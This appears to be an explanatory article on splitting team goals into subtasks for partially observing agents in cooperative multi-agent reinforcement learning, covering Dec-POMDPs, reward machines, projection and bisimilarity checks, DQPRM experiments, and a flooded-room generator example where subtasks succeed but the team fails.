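# Splitting a team goal into subtasks for agents that see little of each other

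## Why a team goal is split, and what an agent then fails to see

Cooperative multi-agent learning and planning is the study of teams of agents, such as robots or computer programs, that share a goal but each observe only part of the world. Such a team can rarely work out a single plan that covers every member at every moment. A common solution is to split the goal into a smaller task for each agent to learn or carry out largely on its own. Whether completing these tasks achieves the original goal depends on what the split leaves out.

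Two robots in a building have to collect a parcel. The opener must unlock a door from a control room so that the walker can go through it and pick up the parcel. A wall stands between the robots, and the walker cannot tell whether the door is locked until it pushes it. Each robot is an *agent*, something that observes and chooses actions. The *state* is the full situation at one moment, which here includes the robots' positions, whether the door is locked, and where the parcel is. An *action* is a choice an agent can make at one step, such as moving left or turning the key. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and a *reward* is a number that scores what happened, here 1 when the walker picks up the parcel and 0 otherwise. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent improves its policy by trial and error to collect more reward.

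The reward for the parcel is the *team objective*, the single goal both robots share. A designer might split it into two *subtasks*, unlocking the door for the opener and collecting the parcel for the walker, each with its own test of success. Each robot then follows a *local policy*, which uses only what that robot has observed. An *event* is a high-level occurrence that marks progress in the task. A *coordination event* is an event that one agent causes and another agent's correct action depends on, whether or not the second agent observes it. The unlocking of the door is a coordination event, and in this building the walker does not observe it.

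### A model of teams with private observations

The standard model for such teams is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the present actions. As Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, the model consists of:

- a set of agents;
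- a set of states, with a probability for each possible starting state;
- a set of actions for each agent, where one action from every agent makes up a joint action;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after a given state and joint action;
- a reward function, which pays the whole team one number for a state and joint action;
- a set of observations for each agent;
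- an observation function, which gives the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action and the state it led to;
- a horizon, the number of steps the task lasts, or a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

A solution is a joint policy, meaning one local policy per agent. A local policy maps the agent's whole history of actions and observations to its next action, because the latest observation may not be enough. For example, the walker sees the same door at steps 5 and 30, but at step 30 it can remember that it pushed without success at step 20.

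Keeping observations private can greatly reduce a team's score even when each observation is fairly accurate. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a one-step example in which a victim is behind one of two doors and two rescuers each receive a private hint that is right 80% of the time. They score 10 if both enter the correct door and −10 if both enter the wrong one. A planner that saw both hints could average 6. If the penalty for entering different doors is 20, rescuers who each follow their own hint average −0.4, so they do better to ignore the hints and always enter the same door, which averages 0. If the penalty is only 2 and the hints are just as accurate, following them is best and averages 5.36.

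A single agent with a partial view can summarize its history as a probability for each state and plan from that. This doesn't work in a team, because the walker has to predict what the opener will do, which depends on observations that the opener has made and the walker hasn't.

When each agent acts only on its own observations, the number of possible joint policies grows quickly with the length of the task, which makes exact planning hard. Suppose two agents have two actions and two possible observations each, and the task lasts three steps. An agent has received zero, one, or two observations when it acts, so there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible observation histories. A deterministic local policy picks one of two actions for each history, so there are 2⁷ = 128 local policies per agent and 128² = 16,384 joint policies. With four steps there are 2³⁰ joint policies, about a billion, and with five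 there are 2⁶², about 4.6 × 10¹⁸.

There are better methods than listing every policy, but they too have limits. In 2002 Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is hard for nondeterministic exponential time (NEXP), even with two agents. NEXP contains the problems that a machine could solve in exponential time if it always guessed correctly. The result means that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size). If NEXP is larger than ordinary exponential time, which is widely believed but unproven, the worst cases take longer than exponential time. The same planning problem can be solved in polynomial time for a single agent that sees the full state.

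The proof by Bernstein and colleagues also shows where the difficulty comes from. It takes any puzzle that asks for a square board to be covered with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match under given rules, and turns it into a task for two agents. Chance picks two squares and shows one to each agent, and each agent must name the tile that belongs on its square. The team loses reward if the two answers could not come from one correct tiling. Since neither agent knows the other's square, they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only by agreeing beforehand on a tiling of the whole board. The width of the board takes only a few digits to write down, so even when the task description is short, the agents may need to agree on an enormous tiling. The result concerns exact solutions in the worst case and does not rule out good approximate policies for ordinary tasks.

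### What splitting offers

A designer could avoid private observations by treating the team as one agent with many bodies, run by a central controller that receives every observation and sends every command. That needs constant communication, and the problem soon becomes too large because joint actions and joint states multiply. With five actions per agent, four agents have 5⁴ = 625 joint actions and twenty have about 9.5 × 10¹³. States grow the same way. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on a ten-by-ten grid with five actions per agent. Counting positions alone, three agents on that grid have 100³ = 1,000,000 joint states and 125 joint actions, so a table with a value for every pairing has 125 million entries. Three separate tables, one per agent, have 1,500 entries in total. The real task also has stages,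 which are tracked by automata called reward machines. Neary and colleagues put the storage for a central three-agent policy at about two billion values, and they ran their central learner only on a two-agent task.

Splitting a team goal saves computation without loss only where agents have little to do with each other. Garrido-Merchán describes twenty agents in a row, each interacting only with its immediate neighbours. Finding the best joint action then takes 475 operations instead of a search through 9.5 × 10¹³ combinations. The answer is exact, provided that the team's reward is a sum over neighbouring pairs.

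Splitting also helps with teammates who are still learning. Suppose that pushing at the door is worth 10 to the team if it is unlocked and −2 if it is locked. If the opener has unlocked it in time with probability q, a push is worth 10q − 2(1 − q), or 12q − 2. Early in training, when q is 0.1, a push is worth −0.8, and the walker does better to stay away. Later, when q is 0.9, it is worth 8.8. Only the opener's policy has changed, and the walker observes nothing new. If the walker has learned to stay away, the opener gains nothing by unlocking the door and so has no reason to learn to do it.

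When teammates keep their policies fixed, as Garrido-Merchán shows, they are part of the surroundings, and the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Once they learn too, the standard guarantees that learning will settle on the best policy no longer apply. In practice, Amato writes, this led early researchers to switch off experience replay, in which an agent relearns from stored episodes, because agents performed worse when each drew different old episodes from its own store. With a subtask, the walker can instead practise alone with a door that unlocks at a random moment. This stand-in for the opener does not learn, so the walker's problem does not change, but the real opener may behave differently.

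A shared reward also makes it hard to tell which agents contributed to it, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose a third robot wanders about a distant corridor. When the parcel arrives, all three robots receive 1, and the wanderer's learning algorithm makes it more likely to wander again. One correction, the difference reward, gives each agent the team's reward minus what the team would have received without that agent. The wanderer then gets 1 − 1 = 0, while the opener and the walker get 1 − 0 = 1 each. Computing this requires knowing what would have happened without each agent. A 2018 method called COMA estimates something similar from experience. It takes the value of the agent's action and subtracts the average value of the actions its policy might have chosen, keeping the teammates' actions fixed. If the opener turns the key with probability 0.25, and the joint action is worth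 1 with the turn and 0 without it, turning the key gets a credit of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

A subtask assigns credit more bluntly. The opener gets its reward when the door unlocks, whatever the walker does afterwards. This signal is clear and early, and it is correct as long as the team needed only an unlocked door from the opener.

### Training together, acting apart

Agents may share information during training but not during deployment, so methods differ in whether agents train with shared information and whether they act with it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes central training with decentralised execution as the dominant arrangement in cooperative learning. Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the learning algorithm has access to everything. In one common version, each agent has its own local policy, and a second learned function, the critic, uses the situation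 and actions of the whole team to estimate how much reward will follow. The algorithm uses this estimate to update each local policy. At deployment, the designers discard the critic, and each agent acts only on its own history.

In the building, the critic could use the state of the lock during training, but the walker's policy could not. Central training can give the walker a sensible habit, such as waiting twenty steps before it pushes, but it cannot make the walker respond to an unlocking it cannot detect. More central information is not always better during training, either. Amato points out that a critic given the true state without the agents' histories can produce biased estimates, because it averages over histories that call for different actions.

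In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) measured how much a team loses when its agents act separately. Their simulated systems had four deteriorating components, with one agent to inspect and repair each, and were small enough for the researchers to compute a near-optimal central plan for comparison. The decentralised policies cost on average 0.3% more than the central plan when the system needed all four components to run, and 10.3% more when any one working component was enough.

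The difference probably comes from how much each agent's task depends on what the others do. If all four components must work, "keep yours working" is nearly a complete instruction. If one is enough, the near-optimal plan is to maintain two particular components and let the other two run down, and agents that cannot confer must settle on the same two. Some of the gap may also come from imperfect learning, since the measurement does not separate its effect from that of the lack of shared information.

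### When every agent succeeds and the team does not

When a team goal is split, the team can fail in two ways even if each agent succeeds at its subtask.

A split can fail because an agent doesn't see an event that its subtask depends on. Suppose the walker practises alone with a door that always unlocks by step ten, and learns to push at step ten. The opener, also practising alone, learns to unlock the door at step fifteen. Each succeeds at its subtask in practice. When they act together, the walker pushes at a locked door, and nothing in its training covers what to do next. The coordination event, the door unlocking, does occur, but it is missing from the walker's *local event set*, the events that an agent can observe or hears about from others. A signal from the lock to the walker would repair this split.

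The other is an interaction that the split left out. Suppose the signal is in place, and the walker has learned to wait for it in the corridor. The corridor is one robot wide, and the opener must go through it to reach the control room. The walker waits, as its subtask requires, and the opener cannot get past. Both robots know of every event they need, so more signals about the lock would not help. The split wrongly assumed *independent dynamics*, meaning that one agent's actions do not change how another agent's surroundings behave, except through the listed events. Neary and colleagues build a strict form of this assumption into their model. They set the probability of a joint move to the product of the probabilities of each agent's own move, so the model cannot represent one robot blocking another. The split must account for the corridor, for instance by giving the walker somewhere else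 to wait.

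## Three agents and three buttons: splitting a task by what each agent observes

A designer who writes the team objective as an automaton can check for missing events before any agent starts to learn. Neary and colleagues developed such a check and illustrated it with a task for three agents on a ten-by-ten grid.

Agent 1 has to reach a goal cell, but a red region lies across its path. A yellow region blocks agent 2 and a green region blocks agent 3. Each region opens when someone presses the button of its colour. One agent can press the yellow or the green button alone, while the red button works only if two agents stand on it at the same time. The task proceeds in this order:

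1. Agent 1 presses the yellow button, which opens the yellow region for agent 2.
2. Agent 2 crosses and presses the green button, which opens the green region for agent 3.
3. Agent 3 crosses and joins agent 2 on the red button, which opens the red region.
4. Agent 1 crosses the red region and reaches the goal.

The team receives a reward of 1 at the last step and nothing before it. Each agent observes its own position but not its teammates' positions. All three button presses are coordination events, because each lets another agent continue. The designer has to decide which of these events each agent needs to be told about.

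### The task as a reward machine

An agent's position alone does not show how far it has got in a task. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that must bring coffee to an office. Arriving at the office should be rewarded only if the robot has already picked up the coffee. The paper introduces a *reward machine*, a finite automaton that reads events, tracks the task's stage and outputs rewards. The machine for the coffee task has one state for "no coffee yet" and another for "carrying coffee", and it gives a reward of 1 when the robot reaches the office in the second state. A reward machine can track stages, loops and alternatives, but it cannot count without limit because it has a finite number of states.

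The version that Neary and colleagues use for teams has five parts:

- a finite set of states, which are the stages of the task;
- an initial state;
- a finite set of events;
- a transition function, which gives the next state for a state and an event, and may leave some pairs undefined;
- an output function, which gives the reward for each transition.

The machines here all give a reward of 1 on entering a final state and 0 otherwise. A separate *labelling function* connects the machine to the grid. It takes the agents' positions and the current stage, and returns the events that are happening.

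The buttons task has eight events. Y, G and R stand for presses of the yellow, green and red buttons, and Goal stands for agent 1's arrival. Because the red button needs two agents, On2 and Off2 record when agent 2 steps on or off it, and On3 and Off3 do the same for agent 3. The team's machine has eight stages.

| Stage | Situation | Events that change the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No button pressed | Y leads to 1 |
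| 1 | Yellow pressed | G leads to 2 |
| 2 | Green pressed, nobody on the red button | On2 leads to 3, On3 leads to 4 |
| 3 | Only agent 2 on the red button | On3 leads to 5, Off2 leads to 2 |
| 4 | Only agent 3 on the red button | On2 leads to 5, Off3 leads to 2 |
| 5 | Both on the red button | R leads to 6, Off2 leads to 4, Off3 leads to 3 |
| 6 | Red pressed | Goal leads to 7, with reward 1 |
| 7 | Agent 1 at the goal | None |

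The sequence Y, G, On2, On3, R, Goal takes the machine from stage 0 to stage 7 and earns the reward, while Y, G, On2 stops at stage 3 and earns nothing. Stages 2 to 5 form a diamond, so agents 2 and 3 can reach the red button in either order or in the same step, and the machine still ends up in stage 5.

### Merging the stages an agent cannot tell apart

Neary and colleagues then choose a local event set for each agent:

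- agent 1 has Y, R and Goal;
- agent 2 has Y, G, On2, Off2 and R;
- agent 3 has G, On3, Off3 and R.

Every event must appear in at least one set. An event that appears in several sets is a *shared event*, and the agents that share it must register it together. Agents 1 and 2 share Y, agents 2 and 3 share G, and all three share R.

An agent's subtask is the *projection* of the team's machine onto the agent's local event set, the smaller machine left when all other events are removed. Two rules produce this machine. First, if an event outside the agent's set leads from one stage to another, the two stages merge, because the agent cannot detect the change. Second, if two merged stages both have a transition for the same event in the agent's set, the stages those transitions lead to must also merge. Otherwise the agent's machine would have two possible next stages for one event.

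For agent 1, the merging goes as follows:

1. G leads from stage 1 to stage 2 and is not in agent 1's set, so stages 1 and 2 merge.
2. On2 leads from stage 2 to stage 3, and On3 leads from stage 2 to stage 4. Agent 1 has neither event, so stages 3 and 4 join the group.
3. On3 leads from stage 3 to stage 5, so stage 5 joins too. The two Off events only connect stages that are already in the group.
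4. Y, R and Goal are in agent 1's set, so stages 0, 6 and 7 stay separate.
5. The only event in agent 1's set that leads out of the group is R, and it does so only from stage 5. The second rule therefore requires no further merging.

Four states remain. Y leads from {0} to {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, R leads from there to {6}, and Goal leads to {7}. Agent 1's subtask is to press the yellow button, wait until the red button has been pressed, and then go to the goal. The steps agents 2 and 3 take to press the red button are merged into the single state {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, in which agent 1 waits.

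The same procedure produces a five-state machine for agent 2 and a four-state machine for agent 3. The table shows the local state of each agent's machine at each stage of the team's task.

| Team stage | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0} | {0} | {0, 1} |
| 1 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | {1} | {0, 1} |
| 2 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | {2, 4} | {2, 3} |
| 3 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | {3, 5} | {2, 3} |
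| 4 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | {2, 4} | {4, 5} |
| 5 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | {3, 5} | {4, 5} |
| 6 | {6} | {6, 7} | {6, 7} |
| 7 | {7} | {6, 7} | {6, 7} |

A local state is final if it contains a final stage of the team's machine. Agents 2 and 3 do not observe Goal, so stages 6 and 7 merge into one final local state for them. Both agents therefore finish their subtasks when the red button goes down, while Agent 1 still has to walk to the goal.

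### Leaving out the yellow button

If the designer leaves Y out of agent 1's event set, stage 0 merges with stages 1 to 5, and agent 1's machine shrinks to three states. Its subtask is then to wait for the red button and go to the goal, with no reward for going to the yellow button. Neary and colleagues use this case to show that some choices of event sets give subtasks that are incompatible with the team objective.

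Agent 1 could perform perfectly when trained on this subtask, as long as the training program signaled at some point that the red button had been pressed. In the team, it would have no reason to press the yellow button. Agent 2 would stay behind the yellow region and agent 3 behind the green one, so the red button could not be pressed and agent 1 would be left waiting for it.

Y is still in agent 2's local event set, but agent 2 cannot cause it. A reward machine does not record which agent causes an event, as Alechina and Logan point out in their lecture slides, *MARL with Reward Machines*. A local event set also does not distinguish between causing an event and only learning of it. Klukas and Neary (2026) later separated these two roles in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*.

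### Putting the subtasks back together

Neary and colleagues check whether a split preserves the team objective by recombining the local machines and comparing the result with the original. The *parallel composition* of several machines describes everything that can happen when they run at once and synchronize on shared events. Each of its states lists one state from every local machine. An event that belongs to one agent moves only that agent's machine. A shared event moves the machines of all the agents that share it, and it can occur only if each of those machines has a transition for it from its current state. R, for example, requires agent 1's machine to be in {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, agent 2's in {3, 5} and agent 3's in {4, 5}. The composition is in a final state when every local machine is.

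The three local machines have 4, 5 and 4 states, so there are 80 combinations. Only eight can be reached from the start, and these are the rows of the table above. In each row, the three local states have exactly one team stage in common, so together they determine the stage. At stage 2, for instance, agent 1 can tell only that the stage is between 1 and 5, agent 2 that it is 2 or 4, and agent 3 that it is 2 or 3.

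The comparison uses *bisimilarity*, a form of equivalence between automata. Two machines are bisimilar if their states can be paired so that:

- the two initial states form a pair;
- in every pair, either both states are final or neither is;
- whenever one state of a pair has a transition for an event, the other has one too, and the two transitions lead to another pair.

In the buttons task, pairing each row of the table with its team stage meets all three conditions. At stage 2, for example, both machines allow only On2 and On3. The split is therefore a *valid decomposition*, meaning that the composed subtasks are equivalent to the team objective.

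A standard algorithm can do this check in time proportional to the number of events multiplied by the total number of states in the two machines, which here is 8 × (8 + 80) = 704. The composition can become much larger with more agents, since ten machines with five states each have 5¹⁰ combinations, about 9.8 million. If the check fails, the designer can add events to the local sets and repeat the check. It would fail here if agent 2 had no access to Y, because the composed subtasks would then accept a green press before the yellow one. The generator task in the next section also fails the check.

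### What the theorem guarantees

Neary and colleagues proved that if the team's machine is bisimilar to the parallel composition of its projections, then a sequence of events completes the team's task if and only if it completes every subtask. Each local machine reads only the events in its agent's set. For example, the sequence Y, G, On2, On3, R, Goal completes the team's task. Agent 1's machine reads Y, R, Goal; agent 2's reads Y, G, On2, R; and agent 3's reads G, On3, R. All three machines end in a final state, so the sequence also completes every subtask.

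The proof first replaces the team's machine with the composition of the local machines, which is valid because bisimilar machines complete their tasks on exactly the same sequences. By definition, the composition reaches a final state exactly when all the local machines do. So if the team has not succeeded, at least one subtask is incomplete, although others may be finished.

This result concerns sequences of events, and a second theorem extends it to agents moving on a grid. Each agent needs a local labelling function, which uses only the agent's own position and the state of its own machine. The function returns an event if, given what the agent observes, it could be happening. While agent 2 waits for the yellow button, its function returns Y at every step, since agent 1 might be pressing the button. Agent 1's function returns Y only when agent 1 stands on the button. An event counts as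 happening when the functions of all the agents that share it return it in the same step.

The guarantee requires that each local function return at most one event per step and that the functions together report exactly the events that happen. To meet the second condition, every event must be controlled by at least one agent whose set includes it.

Leaving Y out of agent 1's set breaks this condition, even though the split still passes the bisimilarity check. The composition remains equivalent to the team's machine because agent 2's machine still requires Y before G. But agent 2 is now the only agent with Y in its set, and no rule based on agent 2's position can determine whether agent 1 is on the yellow button.

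### Bounds on the team's success

Agents sometimes fail, so Neary and colleagues also derived bounds on how often the team succeeds. Let V₁, …, V_N be the probabilities that each of N agents completes its subtask, and let V be the probability that the team completes its task. If the conditions of the theorems hold, then

max{0, V₁ + … + V_N − (N − 1)} ≤ V ≤ min{V₁, …, V_N}.

The upper bound holds because the team cannot succeed more often than its least reliable member. The lower bound is the worst case, in which no two agents fail in the same attempt, so their failure rates add up. With three agents that each succeed 95% of the time, the team fails at most 15% of the time, and its probability of success is between 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 0.85 and 0.95. With ten agents, the range is from 10 × 0.95 − 9 = 0.50 to 0.95. With twenty, the lower bound is 0. To guarantee 95% for a team of ten, each agent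 would have to succeed 99.5% of the time.

The team's success probability within this range depends on whether the agents' failures coincide. If failures were independent, ten agents that each succeed with probability 0.95 would all succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. In the buttons task, the team's success probability is always at the upper bound, because agent 1 can reach the goal only after the red button is pressed, and by then the other two agents have finished. The team therefore succeeds exactly as often as agent 1 does.

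The probabilities in this formula describe agents acting as a team, and an agent's success rate when it practises alone can be quite different. Agent 1 might reach the goal in 95% of its practice runs because the training program always supplies the red button press, but in the team it depends on agents 2 and 3 to press the button. A designer therefore has to check that the practice resembles the real task before putting practice scores into the formula.

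### Practising without teammates

When the conditions hold, an agent needs only shared events from its teammates. Neary and colleagues used this to train each agent separately, with an algorithm called decentralised Q-learning with projected reward machines (DQPRM). Each agent moves around the grid alone and receives its reward from its projected machine.

*Q-learning* is a standard method that stores an estimated value for every action in every position. After each step, it updates the value of the action just taken:

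new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next position).

These experiments used a learning rate α of 0.8 and a discount factor γ of 0.9. If all values start at 0, agent 1's first move onto the goal raises that move's value to 0.8. The next time agent 1 makes the move leading up to it, that earlier move's value becomes 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.576. In this way, the reward gradually spreads back along the route.

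Toro Icarte and colleagues adapted the method to reward machines by keeping a separate table of values for each state of the machine. Agent 1 can therefore learn to act one way in a cell during the waiting state and another way in the same cell after the red press. Each step also updates the tables for the other machine states, using the reward the machine would have given in those states. For example, if the coffee robot enters the office without coffee, it still learns something about how to deliver coffee. They proved that the method converges to an optimal policy when the values are stored in tables.

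Events that an agent can observe but not cause have to be "injected" into its practice, in Alechina and Logan's word. In DQPRM, whenever the local labelling function returns a shared event, the training program confirms it with probability 0.3. Agent 1 stands on the yellow button until a confirmation arrives, which takes about 3.3 steps on average (1/0.3). The red press follows after about another 3.3 steps on average, wherever agent 1 is waiting. In *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information*, Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues (2025) explicitly make an agent's possible moves depend on its own position and the state of its own machine, so a coloured region can open for an agent practising alone once its machine has registered the event.

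Neary and colleagues describe this training as optimistic because the simulated teammates always do their part after a random delay. In training, the chance that agent 1 is still waiting for the red press after ten steps is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. In the real team, agent 2 first has to walk to the green button, and then agents 2 and 3 both have to walk to the red one, which may take much longer. The delay does no harm in this task because agent 1 can keep waiting. But the training doesn't teach agent 2 when to give up and leave the red button if agent 3 never arrives. The proof that learning converges to an optimal policy also applies only to training with simulated teammates, so it does not show that the policies are the best ones for the real team.

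When the agents act together, real confirmations replace the simulated ones. Each agent follows its own machine. When an agent's labelling function returns a shared event, the agent checks whether the labelling functions of all the other agents that share the event have returned it too. If they have, all these agents' machines advance; otherwise none does. Agents 2 and 3 can therefore agree that both are on the red button without telling each other their routes, and agent 1 never needs to be told about the green button.

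### Results on the grid

Neary and colleagues tested DQPRM on the buttons task and on a *rendezvous* task with two or ten agents. In the rendezvous task, all agents must stand on one particular cell at the same time, then each goes to its own goal. Agents can share a cell, so all ten fit on the meeting point. Sharing cells is consistent with the assumption of independent dynamics, which fails in the repairs task discussed later, where a finished agent blocks its teammate.

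The rendezvous grids were the same size as the buttons grid. In all the tasks, a move in any of the four directions had a 2% chance of slipping to a neighbouring cell. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps. During training, the researchers regularly tested the agents as a team and recorded how many steps the team took to complete the task. They repeated each experiment ten times and reported the median.

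They compared DQPRM with three other methods:

- A central learner controlled the whole team as one agent, using the team's reward machine.
- Independent learners each ran ordinary Q-learning and treated their teammates as part of the surroundings.
- Hierarchical independent learners each chose between ready-made options, such as going to the yellow button, and learned both when to choose an option and how to carry it out.

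The independent and hierarchical learners also received a memory of the task's progress. In the buttons task, this memory recorded which buttons had been pressed, so agent 1 received information about the green button, which DQPRM leaves out of agent 1's event set.

| Task | Result for DQPRM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Two-agent rendezvous | Learned a successful team policy more than ten times as fast as the central learner | Hierarchical learners did slightly better than DQPRM |
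| Ten-agent rendezvous | Quickly learned a successful policy | Independent and hierarchical learners did not learn one in the training time allowed |
| Three-agent buttons | Quickly learned a successful policy | DQPRM completed the task 20 steps faster than the hierarchical learners |

Neary and colleagues left the central learner out of the three-agent task because it would have had to store about two billion values. The separate tables for the buttons task need only 6,500 in total. With 100 cells, five actions, and 4, 5 and 4 machine states, the three agents need 2,000, 2,500 and 2,000 values respectively.

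Corazza and colleagues later ran a central learner on a three-agent buttons task with added one-way doors. They used a machine with 515 GB of memory, and the learner had not converged after a million steps. They ran it only twice, compared with ten runs for the other methods.

The rendezvous results suggest that separate training matters more as the team grows. Two agents that learn together can meet by chance often enough to learn from it. With ten, a single absent agent prevents the meeting, and all the agents' behaviour keeps changing during training. A DQPRM agent that practises alone completes the meeting step soon after it reaches the right cell, so it can start learning the route to its own goal much earlier.

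The 20-step advantage in the buttons task probably has a different cause. Neary and colleagues attribute it to the ready-made options, which may have excluded the best policies. While the red region was closed, agent 1's options were to stay in an uncoloured region or go to the yellow button. A DQPRM agent can wait anywhere, and the discount factor makes it worthwhile to wait close to the red region. A reward counts for about 0.35 of its full value (0.9¹⁰) when it is ten steps away, and 0.81 (0.9²) when it is two steps away.

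These experiments show that the method works on small grids when someone has already written a correct reward machine and chosen suitable event sets. They do not separate the benefit of splitting the task from the benefit of building knowledge of the order of the steps into the machine. Researchers have since used the tasks as benchmarks for other methods, though not always in the same form. *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) describes the buttons grid with a slip probability of 0.2, ten times the original figure. If the experiments in that paper used this value, their step counts are not directly comparable with those from 2021.

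## The generator task: when an agent cannot see the event it must wait for

The smallest task that fails the bisimilarity check has two events. The team must do *a* and then *b*, but agent 1 observes only *a* and agent 2 observes only *b*. Agent 1's projected machine finishes when *a* occurs, and agent 2's when *b* occurs. Neither machine records the order, so their parallel composition allows *b* then *a* as well as *a* then *b*. If agent 2 acts first, both agents complete their subtasks but the team fails. The opener and the walker had the same problem, where *a* was unlocking the door and *b* was the walker's push.

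*Synchronized Task Decomposition for Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (Karimadini and Lin, 2009) uses this example to show that some tasks have no valid decomposition for a given choice of local event sets, and how adding a shared event can solve the problem. If the task is *a*, *c*, *b*, and the local event sets are {*a*, *c*} and {*c*, *b*}, agent 1's machine requires *a* before *c* and agent 2's requires *c* before *b*, so their composition allows only the correct order. In practice, *c* could be a message telling agent 2 that *a* has happened.

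### Conditions for a valid decomposition

Splitting a task never removes a sequence that the team's automaton allows. Karimadini and Lin proved that the composed projections can always follow the original automaton step by step, so the main danger is that they allow too much. For two agents, they found four conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a valid decomposition. Karimadini and Lin (2011), in *Cooperative Tasking for Deterministic Specification Automata*, extended the conditions to any number of agents:

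- Order: if one event can come directly after another, either some agent has both events in its set, or the reverse order is also allowed and leaves the same continuations open.
- Choice: if two events are both possible at some stage, either some agent has both in its set, or both can happen, in either order.
- Branches: if two branches of the task contain the same shared event, the agents cannot combine part of one branch with part of the other into a sequence that the task forbids.
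- Determinism: if an agent's machine has two transitions for the same event from the same state, the same continuations are possible after both.

Karimadini and Lin illustrate the conditions with three robots that answer a call for help. Robot 2 enters a burning room through a one-way door and has to come back through a heavy door, which robots 1 and 3 can open only by pushing together. Robots 1 and 3 may take up their positions before, during or after robot 2's journey into the room, so no robot needs to observe both sets of events. However, robot 2 may start back only after the heavy door has opened. Robot 1 therefore reports the opening to robot 2, which then has both events in its set. Without that report, no robot could enforce the order and the task would have no valid decomposition. Robot 2 also reports its return, so that the others do not close the door too early. Karimadini and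 Lin ran this scenario on real ground robots.

The conditions on branches and determinism concern events that an agent observes but cannot interpret. Suppose robot 1 inspects a parcel and finds it heavy or light. Both robots then hear a bell, and robot 2 should help lift the parcel only if it is heavy. Robot 1 observes the inspection and the bell, and robot 2 observes the bell and its own lifting, so each pair of neighbouring events has an agent that observes both. But the composition still allows robot 2 to lift a light parcel, because the bell sounds the same on both branches. Karimadini and Lin solve this by giving both agents the events that distinguish the branches. In this example, robot 2 only needs to learn that a parcel is heavy.

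These conditions assume the automaton may stop in any state, so a designer who uses them on a reward machine must also check that the final states match, as the bisimilarity check does. Karimadini and Lin present their conditions mainly as guidance for design, because a failed condition shows which events some agent needs to observe together.

### When a shared event stops arriving

A valid decomposition can become invalid if a communication link breaks. Karimadini and Lin (2011), in *Fault-tolerant Cooperative Tasking for Multi-agent Systems*, asked which losses a team can survive without new subtasks. They call an event *passive* in an agent if the agent learns of it from a teammate and no other teammate relies only on that agent to relay it. An agent's own sensor readings and actions are not passive. If an agent can no longer produce one of these events, the teammates that share it cannot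 proceed either, and the team stalls.

The team can survive only losses of passive events, but even these can do harm. In the earlier task of *a* then *b*, suppose a third agent hears about *a* from agent 1 and about *b* from agent 2. Agents 2 and 3 must register *b* together, and agent 3's machine allows *b* only after *a*, so the order holds even though agents 1 and 2 never communicate. If the link from agent 1 to agent 3 breaks, agent 3 loses the passive event *a* and its machine shrinks to *b* alone, so *b* can happen before *a*.

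In another of their examples, agent 1 hears about *a* from agent 2 but may do its own work before or after *a*, so losing the message does no harm. In general, a loss is harmless only if the four conditions hold again for the event sets that remain. A designer can use this test to decide which messages need a backup link.

This analysis assumes that an agent drops a lost passive event from its machine and carries on as if the event might already have happened. If the agent instead kept waiting for the event, its teammates could not advance on it either, because DQPRM requires all agents sharing an event to confirm it together. The loss would then cause a stall instead of a wrong order.

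### A generator in a flooded room

In the generator task designed by Corazza and colleagues, two agents on a grid have to restore power during a flood. Agent 1 must fix a leaking pipe (P) and unlock a door (D), in either order. Agent 2 waits behind a barrier that disappears when the door unlocks, then has to start the generator (G). If agent 2 starts it before agent 1 has fixed the pipe, the team fails and cannot recover. The team's reward machine has six stages.

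| Stage | Situation | Events that change the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pipe leaking, door locked | P leads to 1, D leads to 2 |
| 1 | Pipe fixed, door locked | D leads to 3 |
| 2 | Pipe leaking, door unlocked | P leads to 3, G leads to 4 |
| 3 | Pipe fixed, door unlocked | G leads to 5, with reward 1 |
| 4 | Generator started during the flood | None |
| 5 | Generator started safely | None |

Agent 1's local event set is {P, D} and agent 2's is {D, G}. Agent 2 does not observe the pipe being fixed, which is a coordination event. After the door opens, agent 2 cannot tell whether the team is in stage 2, where starting the generator is a disaster, or in stage 3, where starting it completes the task.

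The projections hide this difference. Agent 1 does not observe G, so its machine merges stage 2 with stage 4 and stage 3 with stage 5. Its subtask is complete once P and D have both happened, in either order. Agent 2 does not observe P, so its machine merges stage 0 with stage 1 and stage 2 with stage 3. G leads from stage 2 to stage 4 and from stage 3 to stage 5, so stages 4 and 5 must also merge. Agent 2's final state is therefore {4, 5}, which contains both the disaster and the success. Its subtask is to wait for the door and start the generator, and it receives the reward whether or not the pipe is fixed.

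The sequence D, G, P completes both subtasks and fails the team:

| After | Team stage | Agent 1's state | Agent 2's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | {0} | {0, 1} |
| D | 2 | {2, 4} | {2, 3} |
| G | 4 | {2, 4} | {4, 5}, complete |
| P | 4, failed | {3, 5}, complete | {4, 5}, complete |

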